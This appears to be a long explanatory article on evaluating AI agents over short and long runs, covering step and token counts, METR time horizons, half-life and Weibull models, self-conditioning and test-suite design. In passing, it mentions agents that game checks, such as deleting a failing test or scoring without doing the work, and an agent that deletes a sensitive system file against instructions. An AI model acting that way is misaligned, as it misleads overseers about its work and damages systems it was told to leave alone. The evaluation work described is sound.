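# Testing AI agents over short, typical and long runs

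## Steps, loops and the ways to measure a task's length

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model requests an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses what to do next. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes or something stops it. A job can take anywhere from one pass through the cycle to thousands.

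People who test agents mostly want to know whether an agent completes its tasks and whether it does anything harmful while doing them. Both can depend on how long the work goes on. But "long" has several meanings in this field, and a task that is long in one sense may be short in another. A job that takes a person an hour may take an agent six actions, and an agent can take fifty actions on a job that needs eight. So it helps to start with a single small task and see what can be counted.

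### One small task from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why one test in a shop's code fails, fix the problem, and check that all the tests pass. The software around the model is the harness, also often called the scaffold. In this example, it gives the model three tools, for running commands, reading files and editing files. It also runs the loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

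The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the programmer's request, and sends it to the model. The work might then go like this:

1. The model asks to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the output to the prompt: 41 tests pass, and one expected a discounted price of 90 but got 110.
2. The model asks to read three files at once: the failing test, the pricing code and a settings file. The harness returns all three.
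3. The model asks for an edit that turns a plus sign in the pricing code into a minus sign. The harness makes the change and confirms it.
4. The model asks to run the tests again. All 42 pass.
5. The model writes to the programmer that the discount had the wrong sign, and asks for no tool. The harness takes this as the end.

Each request to a tool is a tool call. Each numbered pass through the loop is a step, which consists of the model's output and any tool results that come back. This example has five steps but six tool calls, because the second step has three. The whole attempt is a run, and the trajectory is the full record of every output, call and result in order. Other names are common. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a run and "transcript" for a trajectory.

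Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, give a formal version. At step *t* the model chooses an action, which is either a tool call with its arguments or a Finish action that contains the final answer. A tool call changes the state of the environment and returns feedback. The model's next choice depends on the request, all actions, feedback and observations so far, and any memory the agent keeps. A trajectory is *T* pairs of action and feedback, followed by Finish. This definition allows only one tool call per step and leaves Finish out of *T*, so the run above would have length six rather than five. Anyone comparing step counts from two papers has to check such conventions first.

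The model receives only what the harness puts in the prompt. In Codex, the harness sends the whole record again at every step, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens (the small pieces it divides text into) that one call can hold, counting input and output together. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request and exhaust the window. To avoid this, the Codex harness replaces the record with a shorter version once it passes a set size, which is called compaction.

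A run also needs a stopping condition. Codex stops when the model produces a message with no tool call. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the basic agent loops until the model calls a tool named submit, according to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*. A model that stops calling tools before then gets a message telling it to carry on or submit, because models sometimes write that they will call a tool and then don't call it. The closing message in step 5, which ends the run in Codex, would therefore lead to a sixth step in Inspect. A harness may also stop a run that reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time.

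A scorer, or grader, decides whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the shop example, a careful scorer would run its own copy of the tests on the finished code, because an agent that had deleted the failing test would also see the remaining tests pass. A scorer can also read the trajectory, and often must do so to catch unsafe actions, because an agent can do harm halfway through and still leave the correct final state. In either case, the score measures the model and the harness together.

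### Six measures of length

The same run gives a different number under each measure. The figures for tokens and time below are invented but plausible.

| Measure | What it counts | In the shop example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken | Passes through the loop in one run | 5 |
| Required steps | The fewest steps in which the task can be done | 3 |
| Conversation turns | Exchanges between user and agent | 1 |
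| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | 25,000 read in total |
| Clock time | Time from start to stop | 1 minute |
| Human time | Time a skilled person needs | 10 minutes |

The number of steps taken is the easiest measure to get, because the harness already logs it. It is the natural unit for setting limits and for locating where a run went wrong. But it describes the run more than the task, because two agents, or the same agent on two attempts, will take different numbers of steps to do identical work.

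Counting the steps a task requires is meant to fix this. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark called HORIZON, defines a task's "intrinsic horizon", written *H\**, as the minimum number of effective actions an optimal policy needs to complete it. In the paper's example, the web task of finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an *H\** of 8 (search, filter by price, sort by rating and so on up to checkout), however many attempts an agent makes. Because *H\** is fixed, a tester can plot success against task length without an agent's wasted actions affecting the measured length.

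*H\** is hard to determine. Wang and colleagues suggest taking it from expert demonstrations, from solvers that know the answer, or from a formal specification of the task. These methods would give different values for the shop example. An expert who has to look for the fault could finish in three steps, running the tests and printing the relevant files with one command, making the edit and rerunning the tests with a second, and then reporting. A solver that already knows the faulty line skips the first step. Diagnosis is most of the work in many real tasks, so a minimum that assumes perfect knowledge can make them look much shorter than they are. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses a less strict measure, the number of tool calls expected in a correct solution, which is probably what most testers can obtain.

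Conversation turns matter when a user is present throughout, as in customer support, where a tester may ask whether the agent closed the ticket within ten exchanges. They are nearly useless as a measure of an agent's work, since one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The word can also be ambiguous in documentation. OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to its software kit for building agents, describes a whole run as a single logical turn in a chat. The same guide describes a max_turns setting that stops a run partway, and there a turn is evidently one pass through the loop. A limit of ten "turns" could therefore mean ten user requests or ten steps within one request.

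Tokens are what the operator pays for, and they show how near a run is to filling the context window. The difficulty is that token totals grow faster than the work does. Suppose the shop example's first prompt has 3,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. The five calls then read 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, or 25,000 altogether, although the last prompt holds only 7,000. In general, with a starting prompt of *c* tokens and *a* tokens added per step, *n* calls read

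*nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. For 100 steps that comes to 5.25 million: twenty times the steps and 210 times the tokens. Bolin confirms that the data Codex sends grows quadratically. He adds that reusing stored computation for the unchanged front part of the prompt brings the cost of running the model back to roughly linear, as long as nothing earlier in the prompt changes. So "this run used two million tokens" could refer to everything sent, to the part not already stored, or to the model's output alone, and these can differ enormously. Models also divide text differently, which makes token counts a shaky basis for comparing one model with another.

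Clock time matters to whoever is waiting and to anyone paying for the machines that host the test, but it depends heavily on factors unrelated to the agent, such as how busy the model's provider is. Inspect therefore also measures working time, which UK AISI's *inspect ai.util* defines as clock time minus known waits, such as the pause before retrying a request that the provider refused for exceeding its rate limit. Working time can be too low, because it leaves out work that one part of the agent does while another part waits.

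Human time is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. Its best-known use is in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. For most of its tasks, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in one hour and once in four hours counts as a two-hour task. For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. People who have never seen a trajectory can understand human time, and it doesn't change when a new model comes out.

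Measuring a task's length by how long it takes a person has a weakness, because the time depends on who the person is. METR's contractors start each task without prior context, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long someone who does equivalent work in their everyday job would need. It suggests reading a "two-hour task" as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

### Where the measures disagree

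An agent may perform 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part of it. Measured by steps taken, this is a long run. Wang and colleagues use this case to argue for counting the steps a task requires instead, because repeated failure at a short task is no evidence about long ones. That seems right as a description of the task, but the number of steps taken is still worth recording. Khanal and colleagues divide the calls an agent made by the calls expected, and use the ratio to check whether they have judged the task's size correctly. With 50 actions against an expected eight, the ratio is above six, which suggests either that the agent is stuck or that the estimate is wrong. The context also gets long, since by the fiftieth action it holds dozens of failed attempts, so any fault caused by a crowded context can appear here just as it would in a large task.

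METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems are independent and 1,000 people could take one each. It says the same of searching for particular items in a ten-million-word text. Its idea of a long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where every repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. HORIZON, by contrast, includes some longer tasks made of independent short ones joined together. It adds up their required steps, plus something extra for switching between them and checking that one has not disturbed another. By that measure, the 1,000 problems would be a very long task.

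I don't think either of these is a mistake, but they describe different things, and the tester's setup matters. If each problem gets a fresh run, the test consists of 1,000 short runs and METR's description fits. If a single agent works through all of them in one run, its context fills, the harness has to drop or summarise earlier material, and a misreading of the instructions at problem 3 can spoil the next 997. A tester interested in long runs can learn from this one, even though the task is no harder in METR's sense.

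The third case is a script that replaces many separate calls. Anthropic's documentation gives an example of this for programmatic tool calling, a feature that lets the model write code that calls the tools. To check whether 20 employees have kept within budget, an agent would ordinarily make 20 round trips through the model and pull thousands of expense lines into its context. With the feature, one script does all 20 lookups and returns only the names of those who overspent, so a few lines enter the context instead of hundreds of kilobytes. The number of lookups and the time a person would need stay the same, but the number of steps falls from 20 to one, or perhaps two with the report.

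This shows that the number of required steps, *H\**, depends on the actions the harness makes available, even though it does not depend on the agent. Adding a tool that runs code may sharply reduce the required steps for half the tasks in a suite, so a step count means little without a description of the tools. Combining actions in a script also affects safety, because the model sees no results between the first action and the last and cannot change course. That is harmless for lookups, but if the script made 20 payments, a mistake in it would take effect 20 times within a single step.

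Finally, an agent may divide its work among sub-agents that run in parallel. One can then measure the run's length by adding up every agent's steps or by counting only the longest chain. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of delegation, counts the longest chain with a measure called critical steps, which it credits to the developers of the model Kimi K2.5. The measure adds up the stages of the run, counting each step by the main agent as one and each group of parallel sub-agents as the number of steps taken by the slowest.

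Suppose the main agent takes 4 steps and launches three sub-agents, which take 5, 8 and 30. The total is 47 steps, and the critical steps are 34. Adding two more sub-agents of 5 steps each raises the total to 57 but leaves the critical steps at 34. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) makes the general point that more sub-agents do not shorten a run if its longest branch stays the same. The paper also divides the total by the critical steps to get an idealised speed-up, and warns that redundant sub-agents inflate it. Here the two extra sub-agents raise it from about 1.4 to about 1.7, though the run finishes no sooner. Splitting the 30-step branch into two branches of 15, if the work allows it, would reduce the critical steps to 19.

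Clock time has the same two versions. *SwarmBench* (2026) adds up the time of all model and tool calls, as if they had run one after another, and divides by the time that actually passed. Neither ratio shows whether the parallel work was useful. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to rebuild a program that highlights log files. Seventeen sub-agents investigated the program's behaviour at once, but none was assigned to write the new version, so the work that decided the result remained sequential. For parallel agents, it seems best to report both total steps, which reflect cost, and critical steps, which reflect delay. The opportunities for an unsafe action grow with the total.

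### Why human time and required steps come apart

Human time and required steps may rise roughly together within one kind of work, but they do not across kinds, so a tester cannot always use whichever is easier to obtain. In a pilot study, Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. The human times are estimates, which the three researchers checked against their own times on a sample of tasks. The exact figures are therefore somewhat uncertain, but estimation error is less likely to explain a gap of about three times.

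This is probably because people and agents spend their time on different things. A person spends most of an hour-long document task reading, while a model takes in a whole file with one call. Software work depends more on feedback. A programmer changes something, runs it, and only then learns what the next problem is. An agent cannot merge those steps, because the second depends on the result of the first. Agents can also fail at tasks that a person would finish in seconds. Wang and colleagues mention agents controlling a robot that can reliably move one coloured cube but fail completely when the job needs three moves in sequence.

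The results in *Beyond pass@1* are consistent with this. Average scores on software tasks fell by about half from the shortest to the longest human completion times, while scores on document tasks hardly changed. A tester who adds pages to a document task may therefore think the test is now long, even though very little has changed for the agent.

The same distinction applies to METR's headline figure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time people need, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR calculates it from a curve fitted to the agent's results on tasks of many lengths. According to METR, the horizon measures how difficult a task is and does not depend on how long the agent takes. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can work by itself for two hours, as people often assume. Agents are typically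 several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, partly because they write code faster and in large part because they take fewer actions. They often produce in one go what a person would build up by trial and error, and they look fewer things up. METR does not publish the agents' own times because these vary so much with the provider and the set-up.

That comparison covers only successful attempts. An agent that fails may repeat the same steps until the harness stops it, so a failed attempt at a ten-minute task can easily last longer than a successful attempt at a two-hour one. Anyone who needs to know how long to leave an agent running, or how much a test will cost, has to work that out from trajectories.

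### Why a tester needs more than one length

These distinctions matter in practice because a result at one length may not hold at another. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped into four bands by how long the tasks take a person. Two of the models, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-4.5 Air, each completed more than 90% of the tasks that take five minutes or less. A buyer who saw only those results would have no good reason to prefer either model. On tasks of two hours or more, MiniMax still completed about 83%, and GLM completed about two thirds.

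Unsafe actions raise the same problem, and a short test may miss them. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent is told early on not to modify sensitive system files. Later in the task it writes and runs a script that deletes one, although the instruction is still in its context. A five-step test of that agent, with the same instruction at the start, could well have found no unsafe action.

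## How success falls as tasks get longer

Long runs are slow and expensive, so testers would like to use results from ten-step tasks to predict how an agent will do over a hundred steps. A simple formula gives a sensible first estimate, but it relies on three assumptions about how agents make errors, and these often don't hold for real agents. When they don't, the formula can greatly overestimate or underestimate how well an agent does on long tasks.

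### The simplest prediction

Take a task that requires *n* steps, and assume the following:

1. The agent has the same chance, *p*, of getting each step right.
2. An error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely.
3. The agent never recovers, so a single error makes the whole run fail.

If each of a run's *n* steps has an independent chance *p* of being right, and the run succeeds only if every step is right, its chance of success is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would then complete about 90% of ten-step tasks but only about 37% of hundred-step tasks.

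To find the longest task at which the agent still succeeds at some rate *s*, set p^n = s and take logarithms. This gives

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, the horizon is 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and 693 steps when *p* is 0.999. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon, although the improvement would hardly show on a short test. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that progress on short benchmarks can look slow while the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially.

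Even when all three premises hold, the same sensitivity makes it hard to predict success on long tasks from short tests. Suppose an agent succeeds in all 50 runs of a ten-step task. At 95% confidence, its true success rate at that length could still be as low as 94.2%, which would mean a 55% success rate at a hundred steps.

The formula implies that the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon is ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1. Because *p* cancels out, the ratio can be checked without knowing *p*, and it should be the same for every agent that satisfies the premises, however good or bad the agent is.

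### A half-life measured in human time

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied the idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human time instead of steps. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard rate, during each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then decays exponentially with task length, as a radioactive isotope does over time, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life.

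Ord's version gives the same prediction for an hour-long task whether one treats it as a single piece or as six ten-minute pieces. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. High reliability requires much shorter tasks. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If the half-life is one hour, the 99% horizon is less than a minute.

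Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of about four close enough to 3.1, given the noise. He judged that exponential curves, which have one adjustable number instead of two, fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curves, and he called for a formal comparison. He also took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

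That last inference is weaker than it looks, because the formula can fit results well even when its premises are doubtful. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the formula to mathematical programming puzzles, again using human time as the length, and reports that real models' results fit it fairly well. But it also notes that solving these puzzles often depends on finding one correct simplification rather than completing a long derivation without errors.

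### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR doesn't assume a half-life. It fits each agent's results with a logistic curve, in which the chance of success at a task of human time *t* is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, since the expression equals one half when *t* = *h*. The slope β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the expression to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times as long as the 80% horizon, a ratio that can differ between agents. METR runs each agent several times on every task and finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that one family does not dominate the result.

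Measured ratios of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon are larger than the 3.1 predicted by the half-life model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) puts that model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of about ten. The half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

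Some of that gap probably comes from the fitting. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but Opus 4.6 occasionally fails one. Fitting these failures requires making the whole curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR checked this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the results.

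Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A rough correction for this noise gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, and the ratio drops to six. METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which predicted results on unseen task families better than any alternative it tested. That fit gives horizons of about 8 hours 20 minutes and 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of about five.

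A ratio of five or six therefore seems safer than ten, though the uncertainty is large, since the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Newer models will not settle the matter soon, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of public models as getting harder to measure. But ratios of four to six across many models are hard to reconcile with a single half-life for each agent, so at least one premise is probably wrong.

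The table shows four invented agents and what a tester would predict for each at 100 steps, based on its results at 10 steps.

| Invented agent | Success at 10 steps | Predicted at 100 steps | True success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 1% error rate at every step | 90.4% | 37% | 37% |
| Has an error rate that rises with each step | 99.5% | 95% | 60% |
| Never fails on half the tasks, and has a 2% error rate on the rest | 90.9% | 38% | 57% |
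| Has a 1% error rate, but repairs each error 20 steps later | 90.4% | 37% | 82% |

### Errors that become more frequent

The error rate of the agent in the second row is 0.0001 times the step number, so it rises from 0.01% at step 1 to 1% at step 100. A ten-step test covers only the steps where the agent is nearly perfect. This is the most dangerous case for a tester because the short test gives an excellent result that is misleading about longer runs.

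Sinha and colleagues looked for such a rise with a task so simple that planning and knowledge should not matter. They gave a model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The test used no tools, and each turn was a single call to the model.

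The first experiment tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answering directly without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to fall that low. Among models with the same near-perfect first turn, larger ones lasted longer, so first-turn accuracy was almost no help in choosing a model.

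An early mistake in a running total makes every later total wrong, which could by itself explain a falling score. To rule this out, Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, checking whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell, which showed that the models were getting worse at individual additions.

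Accuracy might have fallen because the context grew longer, whatever it contained, or because the models were reacting to their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling the share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models learn to continue whatever text they are given, including text full of mistakes.

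Increasing model size reduced the accuracy lost to long histories, but not the accuracy lost to errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped when it contained errors.

Training models to reason at length before answering made a much larger difference. Qwen3 models trained this way kept a stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The reason is less clear. The training may help because it rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations, but the harness also removes the model's earlier reasoning from the context, so each turn starts relatively fresh. The history itself also seems to matter. In models without such training, removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning, while asking the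 models to check their own answers or reason step by step did not fully solve the problem.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in one turn while giving the correct sum at least 80% of the time. None of the models they tested managed more than about six without written reasoning. When allowed to reason in writing, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores are now of historical interest because the models date from 2025. The test is also less sequential than it looks, because a model can add up a list in any order. All 2,176 additions take place within a single pass through the loop, so the figure doesn't estimate how many steps GPT-5 could take as an agent.

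The histories with injected errors are the more lasting contribution because they show a cause of the decline. It is uncertain how far the result applies to working agents, because nothing in the running-sum task's environment reveals a mistake, whereas a programming agent sees its tests fail. However, Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic benchmarks, including ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, an online shopping task. Hou and colleagues (2025) later ran a related controlled experiment on repetitive prediction tasks, and Serval (2026) ran one on material injected into the context. A tester can use the same technique by giving an agent a history with known errors and comparing its next steps with those it takes after a clean history. The error rate may also rise for reasons unrelated to earlier errors, such as the loss of an instruction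 when the harness shortens the context.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The third agent in the table never gets worse during a run. It makes no errors on half the tasks and has a constant error rate of 2% per step on the rest. Its average success rate at ten steps is 90.9%, and raising that to the tenth power predicts 38% at a hundred steps. The actual rate is 57%, because the agent still succeeds on every task in the error-free half.

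The overall error rate starts at 1% per step. By step 100, most runs of hard tasks have failed, 88% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the error rate among survivors is about 0.23%. The agent's error rate on each task stays the same throughout, but an observer who knew nothing about the two kinds of task would conclude that the agent improves as it goes. The second premise fails because success at the early steps is evidence that the task is easy, which makes success at the later steps more likely.

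In METR's data, a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on roughly a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every run, six runs of a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. So a 50% success rate at a given length largely reflects which tasks the agent can do. A particular two-hour task is fairly likely to be one that the agent always completes or always fails, and a few repeated runs will show which.

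Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. For 83% of model-task pairs, all runs had the same result. A statistical model in which runs are independent and success depends only on how long a task takes a human would predict about 60%.

METR's fit assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and allowed any relation with human time in which difficulty never fell as time rose. Their main finding was that the relation was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In this suite, a 30-minute task is therefore only slightly harder for an agent than a 3-minute one, while a 5-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute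 one, though both are tenfold increases in human time.

If an agent succeeds on 90% of 3-minute tasks, the half-life model predicts 35% at 30 minutes, but on Nguyen and Fithian's curve the figure should stay much closer to 90%. A tester who concludes from the 30-minute result that length hardly matters will be wrong about 5-hour tasks.

The flat region has reasonable support. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families left out of the fitting, and the curves scored better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the finding hardly affects recent headline horizons. But it does mean that the growth from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was a smaller advance than it appeared. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that nobody knows how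 success changes with task length beyond the longest existing tasks, which take about 30 hours. Another flat or unusually steep region could begin there.

### Errors that the agent repairs

In the shop example, the agent's test run would have exposed a bad edit and the agent could have tried again, but the formula treats any such mistake as the end of the run. The fourth agent in the table makes errors 1% of the time but notices and fixes each one 20 steps later. In a 100-step run, only errors from the last 20 steps remain at the end, so the agent succeeds 82% of the time. Its success rate would be the same over 1,000 steps. A ten-step test can't measure this ability to correct errors, because it ends before the agent notices any.

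No real agent catches every error, so a more realistic example is an agent that makes errors at 1% of steps and immediately repairs nine out of ten. Its rate of fatal errors is 0.1%, and it completes 90% of hundred-step tasks. A tester who extrapolated from its ten-step success rate would predict this correctly. A tester who counted every error in the trajectories and put 0.99 into the formula would predict 37%, because the estimate of *p* should count only errors that the agent fails to repair.

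Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs by a GPT-4 agent from late 2023 with failed runs by a later model. The later model was markedly better at adapting to mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. They also noticed that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback. Recovery from mistakes therefore depends on the task and the harness as well as on the model. An agent that can run tests can use them to find its errors, but an agent writing a report may have no similar check. Recovery also takes extra steps, so a tight step limit can turn a repairable mistake into a failure.

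People's success rates may fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would leave them at about 6% for 12-hour tasks, but Ord points out that they were still above 20%. Better correction of mistakes would explain this. A mixture of stronger and weaker people would too, just as a mixture of tasks does.

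The assumption that an agent can't recover from a mistake is often realistic for unsafe actions. An agent can correct a wrong line of code, but it can't take back a confidential file it has sent to a stranger. If an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of taking such an action at each step, it will take at least one in about 1% of ten-step runs, 10% of hundred-step runs and 63% of thousand-step runs. Its success rate on the task may stay high at all three lengths.

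### What a success curve cannot show

All this makes it difficult to infer what happens during a run from a curve of success against task length. Ord changed his mind about METR's data in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted the data with a Weibull curve. This curve generalises the half-life model by adding a second number, *k*. The error rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls during a task if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, the ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon would be 6.6, which is much closer to METR's figures than the 3.1 given by a constant error rate.

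Ord concluded that agents' hazard rates decline as a task goes on. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve, as he had noted in a footnote to his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's logistic curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with hazard rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Opus 4.6 easily meets this condition on METR's standard fit. The declining rate in METR's data is therefore consistent with the rising rate in the running-sum task, since an agent's hazard rate could rise during every task and still produce a curve that seems to show a decline.

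The choice of curve also matters at high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve, and that the data are insufficient to choose between them. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Repeated runs can help distinguish a constant error rate from a rising one when the success curve cannot. If the error rate is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to pass a 50-step task twice as to pass a 100-step task of the same kind once, because both require 100 steps without a fatal error. This also holds for a mixture of tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at both lengths. The third agent in the table passes a 50-step task twice in a row 57% of the time, which matches its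 success rate at 100 steps. The second agent, whose error rate rises, passes a 50-step task twice in a row 77% of the time but a 100-step task only 60% of the time. It does better on two short runs because they avoid the later steps, where it makes most of its errors.

Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling error rate for any model. In METR's older data release, results for the five strongest models all suggested that the rate rises, at least on average. The evidence from the newer release is less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. The comparison also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks vary no more in difficulty than short ones, and METR's data cannot confirm either assumption. According to Zhao, AI assistants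 did much of the mathematics, though the central argument is short enough to check by hand.

Even a clear result could mean either that the agent gets worse as it works or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent. Data in which each task is tested at only one length cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhao proposes testing the same task at several lengths, for instance by stopping a quarter of the way through, halfway through and at the end. Each length would be run repeatedly, with deliberate errors added to some of the runs.

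## How test suites choose their task lengths

Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths, but few suites have tasks whose length a tester can change. METR collects tasks and measures how long people take to complete them. Other groups start with a short task and lengthen it in a controlled way. Others choose realistic jobs and then record how long they are. The method affects how to interpret a drop in success on long tasks, because in most suites the long tasks differ from the short ones in more than length.

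### Why a suite needs failures as well as successes

Whatever the method, a suite needs some tasks that the agent can't complete. If an agent passes every task, its limit could be just above the longest one or a hundred times higher. If it fails every task, its limit could be anywhere below the shortest one.

METR's test suite had too few hard tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6 precisely. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so little was left to set an upper limit on the estimate. The estimate was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the jump was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

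Test suite builders therefore have to guess at what task lengths the next models will fail, and make tasks of those lengths before any agent can do them. This is hardest for the method that relies on how long people take to do the tasks.

### Timing people on collected tasks

METR's original suite had 170 tasks. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they came from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of 66 shorter tasks written for the suite. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST. It also removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or an agent could easily get the points without doing the work.

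The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the confidence intervals for strong models much narrower. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the old suite, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

Cost is a likely reason. Timing three professionals on each of 31 eight-hour tasks would take at least 744 hours of skilled work, and more if some failed and METR had to replace them. So the method works best for short tasks, and its lengths are less certain for the long tasks needed to test new models.

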